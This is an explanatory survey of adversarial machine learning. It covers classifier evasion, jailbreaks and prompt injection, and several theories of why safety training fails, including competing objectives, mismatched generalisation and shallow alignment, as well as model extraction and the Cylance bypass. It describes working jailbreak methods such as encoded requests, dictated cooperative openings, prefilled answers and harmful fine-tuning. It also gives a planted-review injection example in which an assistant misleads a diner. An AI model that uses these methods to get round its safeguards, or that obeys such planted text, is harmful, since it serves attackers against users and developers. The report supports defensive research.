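# How skilled attackers exploit the systematic weaknesses of AI models

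## Learned patterns, attackers and what attackers can see

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Attackers of conventional programs look for mistakes in the rules a programmer wrote, but a machine-learning model follows patterns that a training procedure extracted from examples. These patterns give wrong answers for some inputs, and an attacker's main task is to find those inputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024.

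In this report, the target model is the AI model that an attacker tries to manipulate. An adversarial input is any input designed to make a model produce an output its developer or user does not want.

### From scores to answers

The simplest kind of target is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It computes a score and compares it with a threshold. For example, a toy spam classifier might add 3 points for each "lottery" in a message, add 2 for each "free", subtract 2 for each "meeting", and mark anything above zero as spam. A message with one "free" and one "lottery" scores 5. Adding the word "meeting" three times lowers the score to −1, so the message reaches the inbox, although a human reader would still recognize it as spam.

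The score is g(x) = w·x + b, where x lists the word counts, w lists the weights and b is a constant that shifts the threshold. A neural network replaces the single sum with many layers of arithmetic, and a classifier with many categories computes one score for each and picks the highest. Both still convert continuous scores into a discrete answer, and most attacks target the scores.

A language model processes text in a similar way. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability should fall on "Paris". The system picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, and this loop produces everything the model writes, including refusals.

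Developers first train such a model to predict the next token across vast amounts of internet text, which gives it a wide range of abilities, including some they don't want. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward the answers that human raters prefer, until a refusal becomes the likely continuation of a harmful request. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers can target the effects of this later training to recover abilities that the developer wanted to suppress. Refusal is a learned pattern, so it can fail for some wordings, just as the toy spam score fails for some messages.

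Many developers also add filters, which are separate models that check the main model's inputs or outputs and block those they classify as unsafe. Vassilev and colleagues see value in this extra layer but warn that filters can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

### Who attacks whom

An adversarial example is an ordinary input, changed slightly, that a model gets wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, add that the change is chosen to be the worst one available, and that the model gives its wrong answer with high confidence. In the best-known example, from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered a set of photographs so slightly that a person could hardly tell them from the originals. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled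 every altered copy "ostrich".

Such a picture fools the classifier but not a person looking at it, and the harm falls on whoever relies on the classifier's label. Cruder attacks can cause harm in the same way. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-recognition step, some with masks and some with deepfakes, by people trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. If the software had been fooled, public money would have paid for those claims.

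A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Suppose a homework assistant refuses to write finished essays. A pupil asks for a play in which a teacher reads a finished essay aloud, and the assistant writes the play, including the essay. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable input that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In either case, the user is the attacker, and the attack defeats the developer's intention without deceiving any person. If the request is dangerous, the victims are people who never used the system.

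In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them. For example, a diner asks an assistant to summarise reviews of nearby restaurants. One owner has hidden a line in a review telling AI systems to rank his restaurant first, and the assistant does so. This attack does deceive a person, because the diner takes the ranking for an honest reading of the reviews. Vassilev and colleagues observe that in many cases the user is also the person harmed. The potential harm is greater when the assistant can send email or delete files.

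This is possible because an application usually feeds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the outside material to the model through one channel, with no firm boundary between instructions and data. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text that a visitor typed into a form.

Researchers use the terms differently. Vassilev and colleagues call some attacks by the user "direct" prompt injection and the planted kind "indirect". In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) define a jailbreak as a user working against the model's designer, and a prompt injection as an outsider working against the user. The second convention is clearer, since a defence that protects a designer from users may do nothing to protect a user from outsiders.

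### Spam, malware and ostriches

People were attacking learned classifiers years before Szegedy and colleagues altered their photographs. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research field to 2004 and complain that later papers wrongly date it from 2014. The field first studied spam. Spammers misspelt the words that gave them away and added words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they moved the text into attached images. When mail providers began extracting text from images, spammers obscured it with noise, much as websites were distorting lettering to keep bots out.

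Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that nearly all data-mining methods assumed the source of the data does not react to the classifier. Spammers had broken this assumption by reacting to spam filters.

Two groups independently introduced gradient-based attacks in 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting structural keywords. They only added keywords, because removing any could corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear classifier. Szegedy and colleagues did the equivalent for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial example".

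When language models became widespread, researchers applied the same approach to text. Nasr and colleagues describe the early results as disappointing, because automated attacks were slow and required a lot of computation, and skilled people working by trial and error routinely did better. With image classifiers, by contrast, algorithms that needed little computation had outdone any human.

### What the attacker can see

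How an attack proceeds depends on what the attacker gets back from each attempt. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, which the toy spam classifier can illustrate.

With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's weights and can compute gradients. A gradient shows how much the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The toy classifier's gradient is its list of weights, so the attacker can see immediately that "meeting" is the word to add. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access.

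With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's responses, and it helps a good deal if these include scores. An attacker who adds the word "meeting" once and sees the message's score fall from 5 to 3 learns that the change helped, even though the message still counts as spam. For a language model, the equivalent of these scores is the probability of each candidate token, which some services return and others withhold.

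An attacker who sees only the model's responses can make the same change, but learns almost nothing if the verdict is still "spam", because progress is visible only when the verdict changes. This handicap is real but limited. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods against classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also develop an attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in open to inspection, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model.

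Biggio and Roli note that even a black-box attacker knows what task the system performs and can infer a lot from that. If a network sorts animals, for example, the attacker can infer that it takes pixels as input and learned from pictures of animals.

Lowd and Meek objected early on, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), that it was unrealistic to assume an attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier, and they studied how much an attacker could learn by querying it. They were surely right about most real attackers. Security research nevertheless tends to assume that the attacker knows the design. This habit goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

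One reason is that designs leak. Staff leave, documents circulate and patient outsiders work the designs out, and a developer cannot replace a whole design as quickly as a soldier can change a key. Another is that when a defence is tested against an ignorant attacker, nobody can tell how much of the result is due to the attacker's ignorance and how much to the strength of the defence. There is also evidence that keeping the trained model secret protects less than one would hope. In a second version of the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues withheld the trained classifier and its training data from their simulated attacker. The attacker still knew which keywords the classifier counted and what type of classifier it was, and could train a surrogate on 100 sample files labelled by the target. The attack succeeded only slightly less often.

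The same reasoning leads to the idea of an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack around the defence in place. It also shapes red-teaming, in which developers authorise people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers often get more access than an outsider would. When they do, their results show what a well-informed attacker could do rather than predict what the average attacker will do.

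The analogy with ciphers is limited because cryptographers can sometimes prove that a scheme resists every attacker with a given amount of computing power. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable security proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, so the main evidence for most defences is that they have survived the attacks people have tried. That evidence can mislead even when the attacker knows everything about the system. In the PDF experiments, neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool than linear classifiers because the attacking program got stuck where the score was nearly flat. Once Biggio and colleagues steered it towards inputs resembling harmless files, it evaded detection far more often.

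### Average case and worst case

A developer who reports 99% accuracy has usually tested the model on inputs drawn at random from the same source as the training data. The figure is a fair estimate of accuracy on other inputs from that source, but it does not apply to inputs that an attacker chooses.

Suppose a spam classifier misses 1% of spam written without the classifier in mind. A spammer who finds one message that it misses can send that message a million times. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, every copy will get through, even though its error rate on other spam is still 1%.

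The two quantities have different definitions. Write f(x) for the model's answer to input x, and y for the right answer:

- Average-case error is the share of ordinary inputs for which f(x) ≠ y.
- Worst-case error is the share of ordinary inputs for which *some* permitted change r, no larger than a limit ε, gives f(x + r) ≠ y.

Under the second definition, a single bad change counts against the model even if billions of others are harmless. Szegedy and colleagues measured how much the two definitions can differ. They trained small neural networks to read handwritten digits, and two of these networks misread only 1.64% and 1.54% of new images. Both networks read every training image correctly. Szegedy and colleagues then altered those images, either with random noise or with changes computed to make a particular network misread them. They measured the size of a change as the typical shift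 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart.

| Change to the images | Size of change | Error, smaller network | Error, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 5% | 4.3% |
| Chosen against the network | about 0.06 | 100% | 100% |

Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable to people and still left accuracy at 51%. The networks could therefore cope with bad images, yet they had no robustness to a deliberately chosen change a fraction of that size. Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example that looked almost identical to the original for every network and every image they tried, from the small digit networks to AlexNet on photographs.

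Accuracy on clean inputs can therefore be a poor guide to choosing a model. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring performance under attacks of increasing strength. They give a hypothetical example of two classifiers, where the one that is more accurate on clean inputs collapses under weaker attacks than the other.

The worst case is harder to determine for language models, because a user attempting a jailbreak can type anything, not just text close to some original. Researchers mostly report an attack success rate instead, which means little without its denominator. If an attacker makes 100 attempts at each of 50 forbidden requests and succeeds once on each, the rate is 1% of attempts and 100% of requests. A developer whose system bans accounts after a few suspicious attempts might care about the first rate, but the second is more relevant when one harmful answer is enough to do the damage.

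Random testing is also a bad way to find these weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "pockets" among the possible inputs that random sampling around an image will hardly ever hit. But a program that uses the model's error to guide its search finds one near every image it starts from.

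## Why learned patterns have systematic weaknesses

Szegedy and colleagues trained digit-recognition networks that withstood random noise but misclassified every image after a much smaller change chosen to cause errors. A good explanation has to account for both results. It should also account for transfer, since a fault peculiar to one network should not appear in another trained separately.

Researchers first looked for explanations for these weaknesses in image classifiers, where they can measure every input and weight, and later in language models. Some explanations are better tested than others because researchers have altered the supposed cause and measured the effect. The rest fit what attackers have found, but a rival explanation might too.

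### Small changes that add up

The toy spam classifier is enough to illustrate an early explanation. Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 input features and its weights have an average absolute value of 0.1. An attacker may shift each feature by at most 0.01. The attacker raises every feature with a positive weight and lowers every feature with a negative one, so every shift raises the score. Together, the shifts raise it by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0.

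Many classifiers convert a score g into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−g)). A score of −0.6 gives a probability of 35%, so the classifier outputs "no". The attack changes no feature by more than 0.01, but it raises the score to +0.4 and the probability to 60%, so the output becomes "yes".

In the general form given by Goodfellow and colleagues, adding a change η to the input x moves the score w·x by w·η. If no element of η may exceed ε in size, the score rises most when each element is ε times the sign of its weight. The score then rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of features. As long as the weights do not shrink as features are added, this effect grows with n while ε stays the same. A small colour photograph has over 100,000 pixel values, so changes that are each too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

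The same arithmetic shows why random noise has little effect. If the attacker chose the direction of each shift by coin toss, most would cancel out. With 1,000 weights of size 0.1, the score would typically move by about 0.03, and the probability would stay close to 35%. The worst-case movement grows in proportion to n, but the random movement grows only in proportion to the square root of n, so the gap widens as inputs get larger.

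For a linear model, this weakness can be proved mathematically, and experiments confirm it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten threes from sevens, and it got 1.6% of the images wrong. They then made each pixel lighter or darker by a quarter of the range from black to white, choosing the direction based on the pixel's weight in the model. People can still read such digits easily, but the model's error rate rose to 99%.

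Applying the argument to neural networks also requires assuming that a network behaves almost linearly near any given input. This is plausible because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient in place of the weights and took a single step. One of their networks then misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training the network on randomly perturbed digits hardly helped. The error rate was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

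The success of the single step fits the linear explanation but does not establish it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a more direct test. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and apply one linear formula within each. If the explanation held strictly, an image and its adversarial copy would lie in the same region. Instead, they lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

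That verdict seems right for the strict version, but a looser version may survive, since a score can keep rising in roughly the same direction across many boundaries. Both versions show how an attacker can exploit many small weights, but neither explains why training gives any weight to details that people cannot see.

### Patterns that predict well and break easily

One explanation, proposed by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), is that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the correct label, and a classifier trained only for accuracy will use them as readily as it uses ears or tails.

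The argument depends on two definitions. The task has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. E is the average over the data, and δ is a change the attacker is allowed to make.

- A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero. Its value then tends to agree with the label.
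- A feature is robustly useful if E[inf y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero, where "inf" is the lowest value that any allowed δ can force. It still tends to agree with the label after the attacker has done the worst.

Suppose a classifier is trained to label cats +1 and dogs −1. The average agreement between ear shape and the label might be 0.5 on unaltered pictures and 0.4 under attack. For a faint texture in the fur, it might be 0.7 on unaltered pictures and −0.9 under attack. Ordinary training uses only unaltered pictures, so the classifier learns to rely more on the texture. An attacker can then reverse the texture without changing anything a person would notice, and the feature the classifier relies on most will indicate the wrong animal.

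To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues tried to teach a classifier from them alone. For example, they altered a picture of a dog slightly until a standard classifier labelled it "cat", then added it to a new training set under that label. They did the same for every training picture, so nearly the whole set looked mislabelled to a human. They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

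In one version, each new label was random. In another, it followed a fixed rule, so that all dogs became cats, for example, and all cats became frogs. The fixed rule makes the test harder, because a classifier that learned the visible shapes would call dogs "cat" and do worse than guessing on the ordinary pictures.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet (photographs) |
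|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, labels drawn at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels assigned by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the alterations must have carried real information about what cats look like to a classifier. That information outweighed the visible shapes, which suggested the wrong class. This surprising result directly tests the claim that fragile but predictive features exist.

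This account would also explain why adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar pictures will probably learn similar fragile features, so a change that reverses those features in one network will often do so in the other. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The original network's adversarial examples worked most often on the designs that learned most from those pictures.

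Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that fragile features explain every adversarial example. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. So some attacks exploit patterns in the data, and others seem to exploit flaws in a particular network.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, raised a different objection. A feature might help with only one way of learning, and then calling it a property of the pictures would be an overstatement. They built training sets that held mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and used each with four learning methods. One was ordinary training on labels. The other three used no labels and instead had the network match two distorted copies of a picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. They then fitted a simple classifier on top of what each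 network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary pictures.

The lowest of the four ratios shows how well a kind of feature carries over. It was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones on CIFAR-10, and 0.672 and 0.134 on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image set. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a learning method. In line with this, adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the design was the same.

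This objection is strong against the claim that fragile features are properties of the images themselves, which any good learner would find. It is much weaker against the claim that ordinary classifiers fail because they rely on such features, since an attacker needs only the features that the target model happens to use.

Li and colleagues also cast doubt on a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had rebuilt the training pictures to contain only features that a robust classifier uses. Ordinary training on those pictures appeared to produce a fairly robust classifier, which suggested that the weakness comes from the data rather than the training. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger attack, one such classifier was 12.37% accurate, little better than guessing. They infer that both the data and the model contribute to the weakness.

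Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, found evidence that many fragile, or non-robust, features are fragments of things people can see, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained a classifier on relabelled pictures, so that it learned mainly non-robust features, and tested it on pictures rebuilt to contain only robust ones. It did better than guessing, which would not be expected if the two kinds of feature were unrelated.

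The model scored 21–23% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 24–31% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%. Some robust information might have leaked into the relabelled pictures, so Springer and colleagues ran a control with labels assigned by a fixed rule, so that any leak would lower the score. The control scored 11–14% on CIFAR-10 and 22–24% on ImageNet. The effect is therefore clear on ImageNet and slight on CIFAR-10. Where it holds, a developer cannot simply filter the fragile features out of the data, because they are entangled with the robust ones.

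### More features than room to store them

Work from 2025 examines how networks store features internally. A layer represents a picture or a sentence as a list of numbers, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Networks store many more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. One standard image classifier distinguishes 1,000 categories using 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B distinguishes over 128,000 tokens using 4,096.

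Overlap causes interference. When a layer reads feature j, it gets

a_j + Σ a_i (v_j·v_i),

where a_j is how active the feature really is, v_j is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. Suppose the direction for "stop sign" overlaps by 0.1 with each of fifty other features. An ordinary picture activates two or three of them, which disturbs the reading by 0.2 or 0.3. An attacker who raises all fifty by just 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0, as much as a real stop sign might. This is the linear argument again, with hidden features in the place of pixels.

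Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could control the overlap between features. They predicted the most damaging change from the features' directions alone, then compared it with the change a standard attack program found. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the agreement was between 0.92 and 0.97. The networks in that test were linear, so the mathematics more or less guaranteed a close match.

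As separately trained networks arranged their features more similarly, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Correlations in the training data shape this arrangement, so networks trained on similar data should tend to share it. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in attacks on larger image classifiers. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and offer it as an addition to the older explanations.

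*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so makes them overlap, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis had networks represent 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied how often each feature was active, which changes how much overlap a network learns. Networks with more overlap were generally easier to attack. They then reversed the experiment by training networks on adversarial examples to make them more robust, and the overlap fell. The ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as the robust ones.

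In these toy networks, changing the overlap changes the vulnerability to attack, and vice versa. For ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, there is evidence for only one direction. Robust versions appeared to have less overlap, though Gorton and Lewis had to estimate the overlap indirectly. Nobody has a way to adjust the overlap in such a network and see whether its robustness changes. The pattern had exceptions even in the toy networks, where vulnerability dipped at one level of overlap and networks trained to resist attacks were often more robust than their overlap would predict.

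Gorton and Lewis think superposition could also account for the relabelling experiment. In their view, an attack activates a mix of useful features that happen to interfere with its target, and a new classifier can learn from those features. If so, the explanations conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The data would determine which patterns are worth learning, and superposition would determine how an attacker can trigger them.

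### Conflicting aims and uneven coverage

All of these experiments used classifiers or toy networks. Language models also have crowded layers, which adversarial inputs can exploit, but jailbreaks raise the further question of why safety training fails to hold back harmful answers. As *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) points out, the model can already produce these answers, and the attacker is trying to draw them out rather than cause a mistake.

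Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons, the first of which they call competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can look for a request that makes them conflict. Suppose a pupil asks the homework assistant for a finished essay and adds harmless-looking conditions on the wording of the reply, chosen so that an ordinary refusal would break them. Training has penalised the assistant for ignoring harmless instructions, which makes it less likely to refuse. Once a reply has begun cooperatively, the first stage of training also makes refusal less likely, because texts that start by helping seldom break off to refuse.

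The second reason is mismatched generalisation. The first stage of training covers a vast range of text, and safety training covers much less. Suppose the assistant learned Latin from the internet, but every refusal in its safety training answered a request in English. A pupil who asks in Latin might get the essay, because the assistant understands the request but nothing in its safety training resembled it.

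In 2023 Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on the leading models of the time, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own red-teaming. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with none. To test competing objectives, they compared attacks with near-copies that lacked the supposed cause. On GPT-4, an attack that dictated a cooperative opening for the reply worked on 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the opening was neutral. An attack that forbade the usual wording of refusals worked on 25%, but on none when they reversed the rules. With so few requests, 22% and 6% are only seven requests and two. The comparisons also gave weaker evidence on Claude, where the dictated opening never worked.

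Comparing models gave the most telling evidence of mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues wrote the requests in a standard encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. The best version of this attack worked on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, complied with only 3%, and in 91% of cases its reply was unclear, apparently because it could not read the encoding. That inability protected it, whereas GPT-4 had learned to read the encoding without learning to reliably refuse harmful requests written in it.

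Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not fix either problem. The method used to train GPT-4's predecessor penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, even during safety training, so the method itself created some conflict between aims. Safety training must also cover each new ability a model gains. The researchers therefore argued that safeguards must be about as capable as the model they protect, because a weaker filter may not understand requests that the model understands.

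Training against particular attacks did not protect Claude from others in 2023. It refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but for each of the 32 requests at least one other attack succeeded.

New attacks predicted from the two reasons worked, and the comparisons with near-copies also support them. But Wei and colleagues had no access to the commercial models' weights or training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. A direct test of the second reason would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes refusals in Latin, then compare them on Latin requests of a kind that neither had seen.

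Later work has refined the two ideas without quite settling them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the reasons for these failures "insufficiently understood", and tries to explain them more precisely by examining which domains of language each stage of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists one at a time. If safety training covers only familiar patterns, models would be expected to fail on such combinations. These failures are weaker evidence than a controlled change to the training data would provide, because combining techniques may also intensify the conflict between aims.

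### Safety training that stops after a few words

A third account of language models has had more direct tests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. They studied Llama-2 and Gemma, two families of small open-weight models whose original and safety-trained versions they could compare. On 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's openings were just as uniform.

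Qi and colleagues took Llama and Gemma models that had received no safety training, began their replies with a polite refusal, and let the models continue. The share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The models had learned from ordinary text that a text that begins with a refusal usually goes on refusing. Safety training can therefore achieve good results by teaching models little more than how to begin a refusal.

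To see whether it does, they fed harmful answers to both versions of each model, one token at a time, and compared the probabilities each version assigned to the next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the safety-trained and original versions assign to each possible token. It is zero when the two agree. If the safety-trained version gives "Sorry" 98% and "Sure" 2%, and the original gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 2.2. If the safety-trained version gives them 55% and 45%, and the original gives them 50% each, it is about 0.005. The two versions of the real models differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

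The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose safety training cuts the probability of the opening from 0.9 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest at 0.9. The model then gives the full harmful answer with a probability of only 0.0009, so it looks safe in ordinary tests. But if anything gets the model past the opening, it will still complete the answer with a probability of 0.9.

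Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People who write example answers do not write half of a harmful reply and then a refusal. When developers instead reward a model for its own responses, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely corrects what would follow one.

They then changed the supposed cause by training the safety-trained Llama further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer runs for up to 100 tokens before a refusal interrupts it, along with harmless examples to preserve its general ability. The table gives the attack success rate, as a share of harmful requests, before and after this training.

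| Attack | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Text optimised by a program and added to the request, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| The same, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied settings for picking tokens, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| The same, third set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

This is much stronger evidence than a good fit. The extra safety examples may have helped in ways unrelated to depth, but the pattern of the gains suggests that depth mattered, because the attacks that most clearly depend on the opening almost stopped working. The optimised text still worked on almost a fifth of requests, so a shallow refusal cannot be the only weakness it exploits. The retraining reduced general quality only slightly, with Llama's win rate against a fixed rival model falling from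 51.8% to 49.5%.

Someone who can train a model further can remove its safeguards. Training Llama on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues repeated the training but kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, with only weak constraints on later tokens, the rate reached only 4.6%. This result also suggests that most of the safety behaviour is located in the first few tokens.

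Newer papers try to explain why safety training mainly affects the early tokens of a response. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this to generating text one token at a time. Early tokens influence everything after them, so they receive a stronger training signal than later ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a related result: under certain assumptions, common forms of safety training mainly change the model's behavior on early tokens and leave its behavior on later ones close to the original model's. Whether a commercial developer's training meets those assumptions is an empirical question.

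It is also unclear how far the finding applies to the newest models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) says that the safety training of current models is "known to be shallow", but it cites Qi and colleagues, whose measurements come from small models released in 2023 and 2024. It adds a design that avoids the problem. The model works through an assessment of the request and commits to a decision before it answers, and the changes made by training spread across the whole assessment instead of concentrating in the first few words.

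*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful responses from harmless ones far into the text, and more clearly as the response goes on. The signal is weak at the words of the response itself but strong when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So a safety-trained model can still carry usable information about harm long after its choice of words stops reflecting it.

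## How attackers study a model

An attacker can exploit a weakness only if they can find it in a particular model. An attacker with white-box access can look for it in the weights. Without that access, the attacker has to send inputs to the model and compare its responses, and some kinds of response reveal much more than others.

### Scores and labels

Suppose a spammer has a message of 50 different words, and a linear spam filter returns the exact score of any message submitted to it. The spammer submits the whole message, which scores 5, and then resubmits it 50 times with a different word missing each time. Without "free" the message scores 3, so "free" has a weight of 2. Without "meeting" it scores 7, so "meeting" has a weight of −2. After 51 queries the spammer knows all 50 weights, and subtracting their total from 5 gives the filter's constant. The spammer can then calculate the score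 of any message made from these words without querying the filter again.

Many services return a confidence instead of a raw score, but this hardly helps the defender. If the filter turns its score g into a probability p with the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−g)), the spammer can recover the score with g = ln(p/(1 − p)). A confidence of 99.3% corresponds to a score of about 5, and 95.3% to a score of about 3.

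*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same reasoning worked on commercial services. A linear model with d features has d + 1 unknown numbers, and each response supplies one equation, so d + 1 random inputs are usually enough to find them all. The researchers tried this on Amazon's machine-learning service, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a model that read handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost $0.07. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

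Attackers can also use confidence scores to copy models that have no weights to solve for. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a loan applicant is over 40, and gives an answer at the end of each path. All inputs that follow the same path get the same score, so the score identifies the path. Tramèr and colleagues varied one feature at a time until the score changed, which showed them the threshold the tree used. They needed 1,150 queries to make an exact copy of a credit-scoring tree with 26 paths.

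If the spam filter returns only "spam" or "not spam", the spammer learns almost nothing from the 51 queries. The full message scores 5, so removing any single word with a weight below 5 leaves the score above zero and the label unchanged.

The spammer has to search for the point where the label changes, for example by submitting a message containing "lottery" ten times and then adding copies of "meeting". The message starts with a score of 30, because each "lottery" is worth 3 points. The label changes at the fifteenth "meeting", so one "lottery" weighs as much as one and a half "meetings". By halving the range of possible answers with each query, the spammer can find the right number of copies among 32 candidates in five queries. Rough estimates for 50 words would take about 250 queries, and finer ones would take more. The spammer cannot learn the scale of the weights from labels, since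 doubling every number in the filter would leave every label unchanged, but does not need the scale just to get a message through.

Lowd and Meek had worked out a method of this kind in 2005. When Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their own linear models, it took about 2,050 queries on average, about 50 times as many as they needed with scores. They also trained a copy on the labels collected so far, queried the inputs the copy was least certain about, and trained it again. After 827 queries on average, the copy matched the original on more than 99% of tested inputs.

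Withholding scores slows copying but doesn't prevent it. At Amazon's 2016 price, 2,050 queries would have cost about 20 cents. The extra queries may matter more to an attacker who has to avoid notice than to one who has to pay.

### The bias in Cylance's malware classifier

In 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, bypassed the antivirus product CylancePROTECT after working out how it scored files. Its neural network rated each file from −1000, the most malicious, to +1000, the most harmless. To learn what changed the rating, they studied the product's logs, reverse-engineered its code, and read Cylance's patent filings and public talks, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware*.

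Ashkenazy and Zini found that the classifier was strongly biased in favour of one popular video game, which they did not name. Cylance's programmers had probably made an exception for the game to stop the product flagging it by mistake. Adding harmless material from the game to malicious files made them look safe, much as adding the word "meeting" makes spam look safe. The classifier's score for Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, rose from −852 to +999. In a blog post quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy and Zini called their bypass "simple and rather amusing".

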